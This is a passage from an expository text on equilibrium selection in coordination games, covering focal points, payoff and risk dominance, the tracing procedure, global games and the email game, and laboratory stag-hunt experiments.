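All of these explanations assume that people notice certain features of their surroundings. In *The Evolution of Focal Points* (2006), Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson ask how attention to labels could evolve when noticing them takes effort. Two people could coordinate using any of countless details, and nobody can keep track of them all. Whether a particular detail is worth watching for depends on whether others are watching for it too.

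In a simplified example, people meet in random pairs and choose between two doors, earning 1 each if they choose the same door and nothing otherwise. One door has a small mark. Looking for the mark costs 0.1, and people who look choose the marked door, while everyone else chooses at random.

A person who doesn't look matches half the time whatever the partner does, so their payoff is 0.5. If a share q of the population looks, a person who looks always matches with others who look and matches half the time with everyone else. The payoff from looking is then q + (1 − q)/2 − 0.1, which is greater than 0.5 only if q is above 0.2.

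If 15 per cent of people look for the mark, each of them gets 0.475 and would do better by not looking. If they learn from experience, the habit dies out and everyone gets 0.5. If 30 per cent look, each of them gets 0.55, the habit spreads, and eventually everyone gets 0.9. The decision whether to look therefore has the same structure as the stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which everyone looks and another in which nobody does. The boundary between the basins of attraction is fairly low here, at 20 per cent, but it rises with the payoff lost by looking. If that loss were 0.4, four people in five would have to be looking already before it was worth joining them.

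People also have too little reason to start looking for the mark. When someone starts, they and those already looking match each other more often, but the newcomer makes all the extra effort and gets only half the benefit. When between 10 and 20 per cent of the population is looking, one more person looking would raise the average payoff but lower their own.

A population could also learn to look for one feature when another would give everyone a higher payoff. Suppose there are now ten doors. Noticing a mark on one door lowers a person's payoff by 0.1, while noticing a bright light above another lowers it by only 0.01. If everyone already looks for the mark, each person gets 0.9. Someone who looks only for the light can rule out the lit door but still has to guess among the other nine, for an average payoff of about 0.1. They would all get 0.99 if they all looked for the light instead, but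 nobody can gain by changing only their own habits.

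## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Players can still compare payoffs when labels don't help them. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to pick one equilibrium in every game from its mathematical structure alone, without using names, history or culture. In their theory, two games with the same structure therefore have the same solution.

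The drawback is that in the road game and the battle of the sexes, the theory has to select the mixed equilibrium, in which players often fail to coordinate. The theory is more useful when one equilibrium has better payoffs or is safer to aim for. Harsanyi and Selten defined a criterion for each advantage.

### Calculating the two criteria

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In the running stag hunt example, the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag is payoff-dominant because each gets 5, compared with 4 when both hunt hare.

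Risk dominance depends on how much each player would lose by deviating from an equilibrium while the other player stays. In a game with two players, two options each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 at the Stag equilibrium and 4 at the Hare equilibrium. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for Stag and 4 × 4 = 16 for Hare, so Hare is risk-dominant.

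In a symmetric game, this rule always agrees with the test of assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either option. Write a for the payoff when both choose Stag, b for choosing Stag alone, c for choosing Hare against Stag, and d for the payoff when both choose Hare. Against a 50:50 opponent, Stag is better if

(a + b)/2 > (c + d)/2, which is the same as a − c > d − b.

The left side of the second inequality is the loss from leaving Stag, and the right side is the loss from leaving Hare. Both are positive, so squaring them to get the products doesn't change which is larger.

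The two criteria conflict in the running example because a hare is worth nearly as much as a share of a stag. If a hare is worth h instead of 4, the losses are 5 − h at Stag and h at Hare.

| Payoff from Hare | Product at Stag | Product at Hare | Confidence needed for Stag | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 20% | Stag |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 40% | Stag |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 50% | neither |
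| 3 | 4 | 9 | 60% | Hare |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 80% | Hare |

Below 2.5, Stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Between 2.5 and 5, Stag is still payoff-dominant but Hare is risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten also showed that, for games of this size, risk dominance is the only comparison that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a verdict, which may be a tie.
- It gives a tie in a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria.
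- It depends only on which option is best against each belief about the other player.
- If one equilibrium becomes more attractive to a player and all other payoffs stay the same, this never counts against that equilibrium.

The condition about best responses means that the payoff from both hunting stag can rise sharply without changing which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Suppose that each hunter receives a bonus of 100 whenever the other hunts stag. Both hunting stag now gives each hunter 105, while both hunting hare still gives each 4. But a hunter's own choice doesn't affect whether they receive the bonus, so Hare against Stag now gives 104. Choosing Stag still requires 80 per cent confidence that the other hunter will do the same, the products are still 1 and 16, and Hare is still risk-dominant.

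### The tracing procedure

The product rule covers only small games. For larger ones, Harsanyi and Selten imagined players who know that one of two equilibria is the solution but don't know which. The tracing procedure is their account of how such players could reason their way to one of the two. In the running stag hunt it works like this:

1. **The players form a shared prior.** Each hunter has some probability z that the other will choose Stag, and chooses Stag if z is above 4/5. Nobody else knows z, so an observer treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Only a fifth of those values lead to Stag, so the prior for each hunter is Stag with probability 1/5 and Hare with probability 4/5.
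2. **Each player finds a best response to the prior.** Stag pays 5 × 1/5 = 1 and Hare pays 4, so both plan to hunt hare.
3. **The players gradually shift weight from the prior to each other's actual plans.** At weight t, which runs from 0 to 1, a player's payoff is (1 − t) times the payoff against the prior plus t times the payoff against the other's current plan. If the other plans Hare, Stag pays 1 − t and Hare pays 4. Neither hunter ever wants to switch, so the procedure ends with both hunting hare.

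Once t reaches 3/4, both players hunting stag is also an equilibrium of the blended game, since Stag against Stag then pays (1 − t) + 5t = 4. The procedure still selects Hare because it follows a continuous path from its starting point, and that path is already at Hare.

The adjustment in the last step matters more when players start with different plans. Rowena and Colin miscoordinated because she gave him a 90 per cent chance of choosing Stag and he gave her 30 per cent. If we use those numbers as the prior, she begins with Stag and he begins with Hare. As t rises, her payoff from Stag falls from 4.5 towards 0, and she switches to Hare at t = 1/9. He would not have switched to Stag until t = 5/7, so they end up in the Hare equilibrium.

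For any hare payoff h, the prior probability of Stag is 1 − h/5. Against this prior, Stag pays 5 − h and Hare pays h, so the procedure selects Stag when h is below 2.5 and Hare when h is above it, as the product rule does. In borderline cases, both players would want to switch at the same moment and the path can split. Harsanyi and Selten used a second version of the procedure for these cases, with a small penalty that keeps players from dropping any option entirely.

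The weak point is the prior, which assumes that all values of z are equally likely. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) describe the resulting selection rule as somewhat ad hoc. They show that with more than two players, the selected equilibrium can depend on the details of the rule. For example, suppose three hunters are needed to catch a stag, and each gets 5 only if all three take part. Tracing selects Stag if a hare is worth less than about 1.91. A rule proposed by Werner Güth, which compares products of losses, gives a boundary of 2.5 however many hunters there are. Another, by Güth and Kalkofen, is based on the assumption that each of the other hunters chooses by tossing a coin, and gives 1.25. All three rules agree for two hunters, so the two-player case gives no reason to prefer any of them.

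### Which criterion comes first

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory "gives absolute priority to payoff dominance" in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, according to a passage Samuelson quotes from their book. It therefore selects Stag in the running stag hunt example. Writers often report that the theory selects the risk-dominant equilibrium when the two criteria conflict, and Samuelson calls the book a contender for the most frequently misquoted work in game theory for this reason.

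The 1988 theory uses risk dominance when neither equilibrium is better for everyone. Suppose the concert in the battle of the sexes pays the column player 2 instead of 3. The row player still prefers the football and the column player the concert, so neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant. The products are 3 × 1 = 3 for the football and 1 × 2 = 2 for the concert, so the theory selects the football.

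For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten first break the game into smaller parts where they can and remove inferior strategies. They then list candidate equilibria and compare them in pairs, first by payoffs and then by risk. If several candidates remain, they run the tracing procedure from the average of those candidates.

The full theory has some awkward results. Risk dominance can be circular, with A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, showed that in some games where repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves a single equilibrium, the theory selects a different one. This can happen even when the priority for payoff dominance is removed from the theory.

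Harsanyi later dropped that priority in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). He measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used these measures to give every equilibrium a theoretical probability, and selected the equilibrium with the highest probability. He compared all the equilibria at once instead of in pairs, and didn't consider which of them the players would jointly prefer. In the stag hunt example, the incentives favour Hare.

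The reasons for this change were already apparent in 1988. Payoff dominance concerns what is good for the players together, while the rest of the theory concerns what each player has reason to do. In a postscript to their book, Harsanyi and Selten discussed Robert Aumann's argument that players might not reach the better equilibrium even if they talk beforehand. They conceded that we can't generally expect players to reach it unless the players' idea of rationality includes payoff dominance from the start. A theory meant to derive the solution from individual incentives can't simply add that assumption.

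### The case for each criterion

The obvious argument for payoff dominance is that the hunters can see they are both better off when both choose Stag. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a version that invokes Schelling. If the hunters could talk, they would persuade each other to choose Stag. Both know this, so they should be able to choose it without talking. Team reasoning also leads to Stag.

Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming collective rationality outright. Each hunter controls only one of the two choices, so the fact that both would do better with Stag gives a hunter a reason to choose it only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that the other will choose it too.

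They illustrate this with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, whom you can't contact, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is better for both than both declining, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90 per cent sure of the other person. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk first. I suspect they're right, though

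 the sheer size of the possible loss may put people off as much as doubt about the other person does.

The argument for risk dominance starts with a hunter who has no idea what the other will do. This hunter might treat both choices as equally likely, and Hare is then better. The belief needn't be exactly 50:50, because Hare is the best response as long as the probability that the other chooses Stag is at most 80 per cent.

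But the hunters are not completely ignorant, since each knows that the other sees the same payoffs. If each assumes a 50:50 chance that the other will choose Stag, both choose Hare, and that belief turns out to be wrong. The tracing procedure corrects this by adjusting the belief until it matches what the players do. Payoff dominance needs no such correction, because two players who both use it expect each other to choose Stag and are right. Players can coordinate by either criterion if both use the same one, but neither criterion explains why they would choose it over the other.

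The example with the bonus of 100 also makes risk dominance look less attractive, since it's hard to believe that two people would settle for 4 each when they could have 105. A defender of risk dominance can answer that neither hunter has any more reason to choose Stag than before. The two sides then disagree about whether a large shared gain makes people more confident in each other, which is a psychological question. Other theorists have tried to justify risk dominance by deriving it from noisy information about payoffs or from rare mistakes in a large population.

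### An option that nobody should choose

Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987) ran an early experiment on whether dominated strategies, which rational players would ignore, can affect which equilibrium players reach. *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990, reports the results for symmetric games in which one equilibrium was better for both players. People did not always reach the better equilibrium, and changing the payoffs attached to a dominated strategy could change which one they reached.

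For example, suppose we add a third option, Help, to the stag hunt. Help pays 6 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Hare pays 7 against Help and 4 against anything else, so Hare is always better than Help and a rational player would never choose Help. Suppose a hunter thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will choose Stag, a 20 per cent chance of Hare and a 10 per cent chance of Help. Hare then has an expected payoff of 4.3. If Stag pays nothing against Help, its expected payoff is 3.5 and the hunter chooses Hare. Raising Stag's payoff against Help to 20 increases its expected payoff to 5.5, so the hunter chooses Stag, even though the equilibria are the same.

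Ross and colleagues found that a modified tracing procedure fitted their results. In their version, the prior assigns some probability to the opponent playing the cooperative strategy, even if that strategy is dominated. This supports the general idea that people start from a rough expectation and respond to it, but it counts against Harsanyi and Selten's prior, which excludes dominated strategies.

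### Same criteria, different incentives

Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games that differ in how much a player gains by choosing the best response. In all three, Stag is the best response only if the other player is more than 80 per cent likely to choose it, so the games have the same mixed equilibrium. Stag is payoff-dominant and Hare is risk-dominant in each game, and the products of losses are in the ratio 1 to 16, as in the running example.

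| Incentive | Both Stag | Stag alone | Hare against Stag | Both Hare | Hare's advantage at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 15 |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Weak | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 4.5 |

For each game, 64 people played 75 rounds in groups of eight, with random partners. With the strong incentive, 53 per cent chose Stag in the first round and 31 per cent in the eighth. With the medium incentive, the share fell from 70 to 55 per cent. For the weak incentive, the available figures combine this experiment with a later one that used equivalent payoffs. There the share fell only slightly, from 75 to 71 per cent.

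These first-round shares are all below 80 per cent, so Hare was the better choice on average in every game. Its advantage was about 13.5 points with the strong incentive, 2.5 with the medium one and less than 1 with the weak one, and people abandoned Stag fastest when that advantage was largest. Samuelson (2005), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, writes that the experiment links the speed of learning to the incentive to adjust and gives some hint that learning can be important.

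Learning can't be the whole explanation, since the shares already differed in the first round. The payoffs also differ in other ways. With the strong incentive, Hare pays either 35 or 40, so its payoff is nearly certain, and the Stag equilibrium pays only 5 more than the Hare equilibrium. With the weak incentive, Hare can pay as little as 12, and the Stag equilibrium pays 33 more than the Hare equilibrium.

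A follow-up experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated two of these differences. A stronger incentive had no effect on how often people chose Stag when the ranges of the two options' payoffs stayed in the same proportion. People chose Hare much more often when it became relatively safer and the incentive stayed the same. The experiment also confirmed that a stronger incentive makes people more likely to choose a best response and more sensitive to the results of earlier rounds. So the incentive seems to affect how people adjust, while at least some of the difference in their choices comes from how safe Hare looks.

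### What predicts the choice of Stag

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. In three of these experiments, a total of 80 participants played games equivalent to the running stag hunt example. About 41 per cent of them chose Stag in the first round, but only 13 per cent did in the eighth.

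Risk dominance predicts play well there, but less well elsewhere. In other games where Hare was risk-dominant, everyone in some groups had settled on Stag by the eighth round, while other groups had abandoned it completely. A better predictor was the size of Stag's basin of attraction, here the highest probability of Hare at which Stag is still a best response (1/5 in the running example). By the eighth round, people chose Stag more often when its basin was larger, and whether the basin was above or below one half made no detectable further difference. However, only two of the 18 sets of payoffs made Stag risk-dominant, so the older data provided little evidence about that case.

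Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with 16 stag hunts, half of which made Stag risk-dominant. In the main version, 70 students at Brown University played all 16 games at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. Players always earned 90 if both chose Stag and 60 if both chose Hare, while the other two payoffs varied. The table shows half of the games.

| Hare against Stag | Stag alone | Stag's basin | Chose Stag, first round (%) | Chose Stag, last round (%) |
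|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84 | 97 |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74 | 80 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63 | 57 |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59 | 40 |
| 65 | 30 | 0.45 | 56 | 36 |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47 | 20 |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60 | 50 |
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40 | 9 |

Stag is payoff-dominant in every row, so payoff dominance alone can't explain why its share in the last round ranges from 9 to 97 per cent. Risk dominance explains the variation better, but behaviour did not change sharply at a basin of 0.5. With a basin of 0.53, Stag satisfies both criteria, yet most people had stopped choosing it by the end. With a basin of 0.57, more than 90 per cent of one group came to choose Stag, but in another group the share fell below 20 per cent. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a similar failure in a different two-by-two game, where only half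 of the participants chose the strategy that satisfies both criteria.

Basin size doesn't fully explain the students' choices either. Half of them still chose Stag in the last round of the game with a basin of 0.20, more than in several games with much larger basins. In that game, a player who alone leaves one of the two equilibria loses 5 or 20, depending on the equilibrium. These losses are the same as in Battalio and colleagues' medium game, and small compared with payoffs of 60 to 90. Students gave up little by choosing Stag, which may be why so many kept doing so.

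Risk aversion could also make people choose Hare, whatever they think their partners will do. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a version in which points were chances of winning a fixed $35 prize. A player who wants the best chance of winning should then maximise expected points, however much they dislike risk. By the last round, results did not differ significantly from the main version in any of the 16 games. This suggests that people who chose Hare did so mostly because they doubted their partners.

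Dal Bó and colleagues gave other students just one of the games, and these students chose Stag much more often than those who played all 16. In the game with a basin of 0.38, Hare was risk-dominant, yet the share of these students choosing Stag rose with experience to a high level. Among those who played all the games, it fell to 20 per cent.

One possible reason is that 16 games are harder to think about than one. But when Dal Bó and colleagues complicated the single game by giving it five options and five equilibria, people behaved much as they had with two options. Another possibility is that people's choices in one game depend on the other games they face. Harsanyi and Selten's theory rules this out by design, since it gives a game the same solution wherever it arises.

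## How small doubts about payoffs can leave one equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten solved each game in isolation. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, treated a game as one of many that the players might be facing. In their model, called a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with a small private error. The players know the payoffs almost exactly, but the payoffs are no longer common knowledge, and this can leave only one equilibrium.

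### Two hunters and an unknown hare

Suppose a shared stag is still worth 5, but Hare gives a payoff θ that neither hunter knows exactly. Every value of θ from −5 to 10 is equally likely (a negative value means that the effort of hunting hares outweighs their value). Each hunter sees a private signal equal to θ plus an error. The two hunters' errors are independent, and each is equally likely to be any value between −0.1 and 0.1.

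A hunter with a signal above 5 should choose Hare whatever the other does, because a hare is worth more on average than a shared stag. A hunter with a signal below 0 should choose Stag, because Hare yields less on average than the 0 from hunting stag alone. If θ were common knowledge, both equilibria would exist at every value between 0 and 5.

With private signals, what hunters do at the two ends of the range affects what they do in the middle. If a hunter's signal is exactly 5, the other hunter's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, and if it is higher, the other hunts hare. Stag is therefore worth at most 2.5, while Hare is worth 5. Hare is also better at signals a little below 5, down to about 4.85. At that point, the other hunter's signal has a 3 per cent chance of being above 5, so Stag is worth at most 0.97 × 5 = 4.85.

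Both hunters can work this out, so each knows the other will choose Hare at any signal above 4.85. Repeating the calculation with this boundary lowers it to 4.72, then 4.60, and so on. The same reasoning applies to low signals. A hunter with a signal of 0 knows that half the time the other's signal is below 0, so Stag is worth at least 2.5 and Hare is worth nothing. The lower boundary therefore rises from 0 to 0.15, then 0.28, then 0.40.

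A boundary stops moving only when a hunter whose signal equals it is indifferent between Stag and Hare. This hunter thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the expected payoff is 2.5 from Stag and equal to the signal from Hare. Both boundaries therefore converge on 2.5. Each hunter chooses Stag if their signal is below this cutoff and Hare if it is above. If θ is 4, both signals are at least 3.9, so both hunt hare.

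This is the same procedure that finds rationalizable strategies. It removed no strategies from the original stag hunt, but here it determines the choice at every signal except 2.5. Smaller errors don't move the cutoff, though the boundaries take more rounds to approach it.

Values of θ above 5 matter even when both hunters know that θ is about 4, because neither knows exactly what signal the other received. A hunter with a signal of 4 knows that the other's signal could be almost 4.2, and a hunter with that signal would think the first hunter's could be almost 4.4. A few more steps of this reasoning reach signals above 5, where Hare is dominant. So both hunters know that a hare is worth less than a share of a stag, but this isn't common knowledge.

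The cutoff of 2.5 is also where risk dominance switches from Stag to Hare. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that, in games with two players and two options, players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks toward zero. This result depends little on the players' prior beliefs or the distribution of the errors, but players must start out uncertain enough to think that either option could be dominant.

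Their argument justifies risk dominance better than assuming that each hunter thinks the other equally likely to choose either option. In the global game, only a hunter at the cutoff has that belief. A hunter with a signal of 4 is certain, correctly, that the other will choose Hare.

### More than two hunters

If n hunters must all take part to catch a stag, the cutoff falls to 5/n. A hunter whose signal is exactly at the cutoff is equally likely to have any rank among the n signals. The others all hunt stag only if this hunter's signal is the highest, which has probability 1/n, so the expected payoff from Stag is 5/n.

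Van Damme and Carlsson also give the general rule that, at the cutoff, a hunter treats every possible number of other stag hunters, from none to n − 1, as equally likely. If any two of three hunters can catch a stag and each hunter who takes part gets 5, hunting stag fails only when neither of the others joins in. The cutoff is therefore 5 × 2/3 = 3.33, twice the 1.67 when all three are needed.

When three hunters must all take part, the cutoff is 1.67, while the other selection rules give 1.91, 2.5 and 1.25. So the link to Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance doesn't carry over to larger groups. With ten hunters the cutoff is only 0.5, so they would all hunt hares worth 1 each even though a stag would give each of them 5.

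Large groups plausibly find it harder to trust a plan that one person can ruin. In *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, Crawford (1997) describes a stag hunt where a share of the stag is worth 2 and hunting rabbits pays 1. He reports that most people choose the stag in small groups but not in large ones. The cutoff for that game is 2/n, which equals the rabbit payoff for two hunters and is lower for larger groups, so larger groups should hunt rabbits.

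Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and options, provided that choosing a higher option becomes more attractive when others choose higher ones. But they found that in these larger games, which equilibrium survives may depend on exactly how people's errors are distributed, so an analyst who doesn't know the distribution might not be able to tell which one it is.

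### Doubts about a shared payoff

The cutoff argument also depends on both hunters having signals about the same θ. Suppose each hunter usually finds a hare worth 4 but has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding one worth 6. A hunter who finds the ordinary hare learns nothing about what the other has found. If both hunters choose Stag when their own hare is worth 4 and Hare when it is worth 6, Stag yields 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 on average. This is more than 4 but less than 6, so the strategy is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both hunters always to choose Hare.

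With more hunters, somebody is more likely to find the better hare. If all must take part, the first equilibrium survives with up to 23 hunters at these payoffs, because the chance that none of the other 22 finds a better hare is 0.99 to the power of 22, just above the required 0.8. John Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that small independent disturbances to payoffs generally leave all of a game's equilibria intact. Van Damme and Carlsson argue that which kind of doubt to assume depends on the situation. Their own model seems right for hunters estimating how many hares are in the forest, but not for hunters who might each find an unusually good one.

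### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows how much a small gap in common knowledge can matter. In a version with the stag hunt payoffs, the forest has a stag in it half the time, and only Rowena can see whether it does. If there is no stag, Hare still yields 4 and Stag yields nothing. If there is one, her computer automatically sends Colin a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, so the computers send 100 messages on average.

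When there is no stag, Rowena hunts hare. If Colin receives no message, he is 99 per cent sure there is no stag, so he hunts hare too.

Suppose Rowena sees a stag but receives no confirmation. Either her message or Colin's confirmation was lost. Her message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because Colin could confirm only if it arrived. If it was lost, Colin is hunting hare. Hunting stag is therefore worth slightly less than 2.5 to her at best, so she hunts hare. Colin faces the same problem if he has received one message but no reply to his confirmation. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that Rowena never got his confirmation, in which case she is hunting hare.

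The argument extends to any number of messages. After 50 messages have arrived, both players know there is a stag, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of steps, but they still hunt hare. If the stag's presence were common knowledge, hunting it together would be an equilibrium.

This result partly depends on the computers' automatic replies. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) examined a version in which messages are voluntary and costly, and found several equilibria. In one, players ignore messages. In another, the informed player sends a single message and the players coordinate whenever it arrives. With the numbers above, Rowena would expect 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 from Stag, less the cost of the message. She doesn't know whether Colin received it, but she isn't expecting a reply, so not getting one doesn't add to her doubt.

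### When speculators attack a currency

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) helped make global games influential in economics. A government that pegs its currency promises to keep the exchange rate fixed. Speculators can bet against the peg by selling the currency, and if enough of them do, defending the peg becomes too expensive. Some pegs are so weak that they fall without an attack, and some are so strong that attacking them can't be profitable. For pegs in between, an attack succeeds if speculators expect it to, so the model has two equilibria when everyone knows the peg's strength.

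Morris and Shin objected that the two-equilibrium account doesn't explain why an attack happens when it does. Europe's exchange rate system had been vulnerable for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. Morris and Shin showed that if each speculator gets a slightly noisy private signal of the state of the economy, the peg falls whenever that state is below one critical value.

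*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) uses a simpler version that makes the critical value easy to calculate. Let s be the share of speculators who must attack to break the peg. An attack costs each attacker c and pays 1 if it succeeds. When private signals are very precise, a speculator at the cutoff treats every share of attackers from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − s. The speculator is indifferent when 1 − s = c. If attacking costs 0.2, pegs with s below 0.8 fall. Raising the cost to 0.4, perhaps with a tax on currency trades, lowers the critical value to 0.6.

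A model with two equilibria can't yield this prediction without a separate theory of what speculators expect. But the prediction depends on the assumption that speculators rely mainly on private information, and currency traders read the same news and watch the same prices.

### Public information and market prices

Suppose that all the speculators also see a public signal of the peg's strength, such as an official report. Everyone knows that the others have seen it, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. If both kinds of signal have normally distributed errors, Angeletos and Werning's version has a unique equilibrium for every value of the public signal only if

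σ_private ≤ √(2π) × σ_public²

where each σ is the standard deviation of the error. If the public signal's standard deviation is 0.2, the private one can be at most about 0.1. Halving the public signal's to 0.1 reduces that limit to a quarter, about 0.025. So uniqueness requires private signals to become much more precise as public information improves.

Angeletos and Werning's main contribution was to show why even very good private information can fail to restore a single equilibrium when people trade. Traders with better private information respond to it more strongly, so market prices reveal more of it to everyone. In their model, halving the private errors cuts the error in the price to a quarter. To guarantee a single equilibrium, private errors must stay below a limit, and that limit then falls to a sixteenth of its previous level, although the errors themselves have only halved. When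 the noise is small enough, there are several equilibria again.

They obtained similar results when people observe a noisy signal of what others are doing instead of a price, as depositors might during a bank run. This seems to me

 a serious problem for applying global games to financial crises, since prices and queues are exactly what people watch in a crisis. It matters less where people must choose before any such evidence appears.

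### Other small doubts select other outcomes

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz raised a more general objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability* (2007). They showed that if the possible payoffs vary enough for each option to be dominant under some of them, a suitable small change to players' beliefs can make any rationalizable option the only rationalizable one. The change is small in the sense that it affects only beliefs many steps along the chain of what players believe about each other's beliefs.

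A chain of possible hunters shows how this could favour Stag when a hare is worth 4. The first believes a hare is worth −1, and so hunts stag. The second believes a hare is worth 4 but is certain of facing the first, so Stag is the best response. The third also believes a hare is worth 4 and is certain of facing the second, and so on. The hundredth hunter believes a hare is worth 4, believes the other hunter believes this, and so on for dozens more steps, just as if the value were common knowledge. Yet Stag is this hunter's only rationalizable choice. If the first hunter instead believed a hare was worth 6, everyone in the chain would hunt hare.

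Global games select the risk-dominant equilibrium because of the particular doubts they involve. A lack of common knowledge doesn't favour that equilibrium by itself. A defender of global games can reply that noisy measurement is common, whereas a chain of confident mistakes about other people's beliefs is contrived. That is a good reason to prefer one model in a given case, but only if we know something about how people got their information.

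Simpler beliefs can also move the cutoff. In *Investor Sentiments*, Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008) found that when players don't start from the same prior beliefs, outcomes depend on how likely a player thinks it is that someone else is more optimistic, even when uncertainty about payoffs almost vanishes. If each hunter at the cutoff thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the other is more inclined to hunt stag, the cutoff rises from 2.5 to 0.85 × 5 = 4.25. Both would then hunt stag when a hare is worth 4.

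### Public and private signals in the laboratory

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran an experiment based on the currency model. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each session, 15 students chose repeatedly between a safe option that paid 20 or 50 and a risky option that paid Y if enough of them chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied between 10 and 90, and when it was higher, fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each student saw a private signal within 10 of it.

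Most students took the risk only above some threshold. The table shows the average value of Y at which the risky option began to succeed, alongside the values predicted by payoff dominance when Y is public and by the unique equilibrium when signals are private.

| Safe payoff | Players needed at Y = 50 | Payoff dominance | Private-signal equilibrium | Observed, public | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
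| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 26.6 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 |

The rows where five players were needed come from only two sessions for each kind of information. Even so, thresholds rose when the safe option paid more and when the risky option needed more people, as global games predict. Payoff dominance predicts that the number of people needed has no effect. But when the safe payoff was 50, students chose the risky option at values of Y well below the private-signal equilibrium.

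Public information lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points on average, so students coordinated on the risky option slightly more often. It didn't make their behaviour harder to predict. With public information, a single value of Y separated failures from successes in 24 of 26 sets of eight rounds, compared with 9 of 24 with private signals. Some of that difference comes from the random errors in the signals. The theory allows several equilibria only when Y is public, but Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that this made outcomes unstable.

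The researchers could explain the public-information results fairly well by assuming that each student thought every other student had a two-thirds chance of taking the risk. They arrived at that figure after seeing the data, so it needed testing on other data.

### More precise signals

Heinemann and colleagues kept the size of the private errors fixed, but Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied it in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* to see whether behaviour approaches risk dominance as the errors shrink. Students at New York University played in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. Each chose between a safe option that paid 0 and a risky option that cost 18. The risky option paid an unknown amount if both players chose it or if the amount was at least 100. This amount averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 50.

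With no noise, taking the risk together is worthwhile whenever the amount exceeds 18, but the risk-dominant threshold is 36, twice the cost.

| Standard deviation of signal error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |

In theory, players should set lower thresholds when signals are noisy, because they should then rely more on knowing that the average prize is 50. Students instead took the risk more readily when their signals were precise. With no noise, more than three quarters set their threshold at the efficient value of 18. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, students earned an average of 34.5 per round, compared with the 23.6 they could have expected by following the theory.

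Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient thresholds in a version with precise signals and new partners each round, which suggests that the efficient thresholds didn't depend on keeping the same partner throughout. They also asked other students to estimate the prize and the chance that their partner would take the risk. Estimates of the prize were fairly accurate, especially with more precise signals. Students overestimated the chance that their partner would take the risk when signals were precise and underestimated it when signals were noisy.

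This undermines the step that gives global games their cutoff. With very precise signals, a player at the threshold should think the partner is equally likely to take the risk or not. But a threshold of 27.6 makes sense for someone who puts the chance of the partner taking the risk at about 65 per cent, since 0.65 × 27.6 is roughly 18. That is close to the two-thirds in Heinemann and colleagues' results, although the games differ and the agreement may be a coincidence. Knowing the payoffs more precisely seems to make people more confident that their partners will take the risk, even when in theory they should think the chance is only 50 per cent.

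## Learning from repeated play

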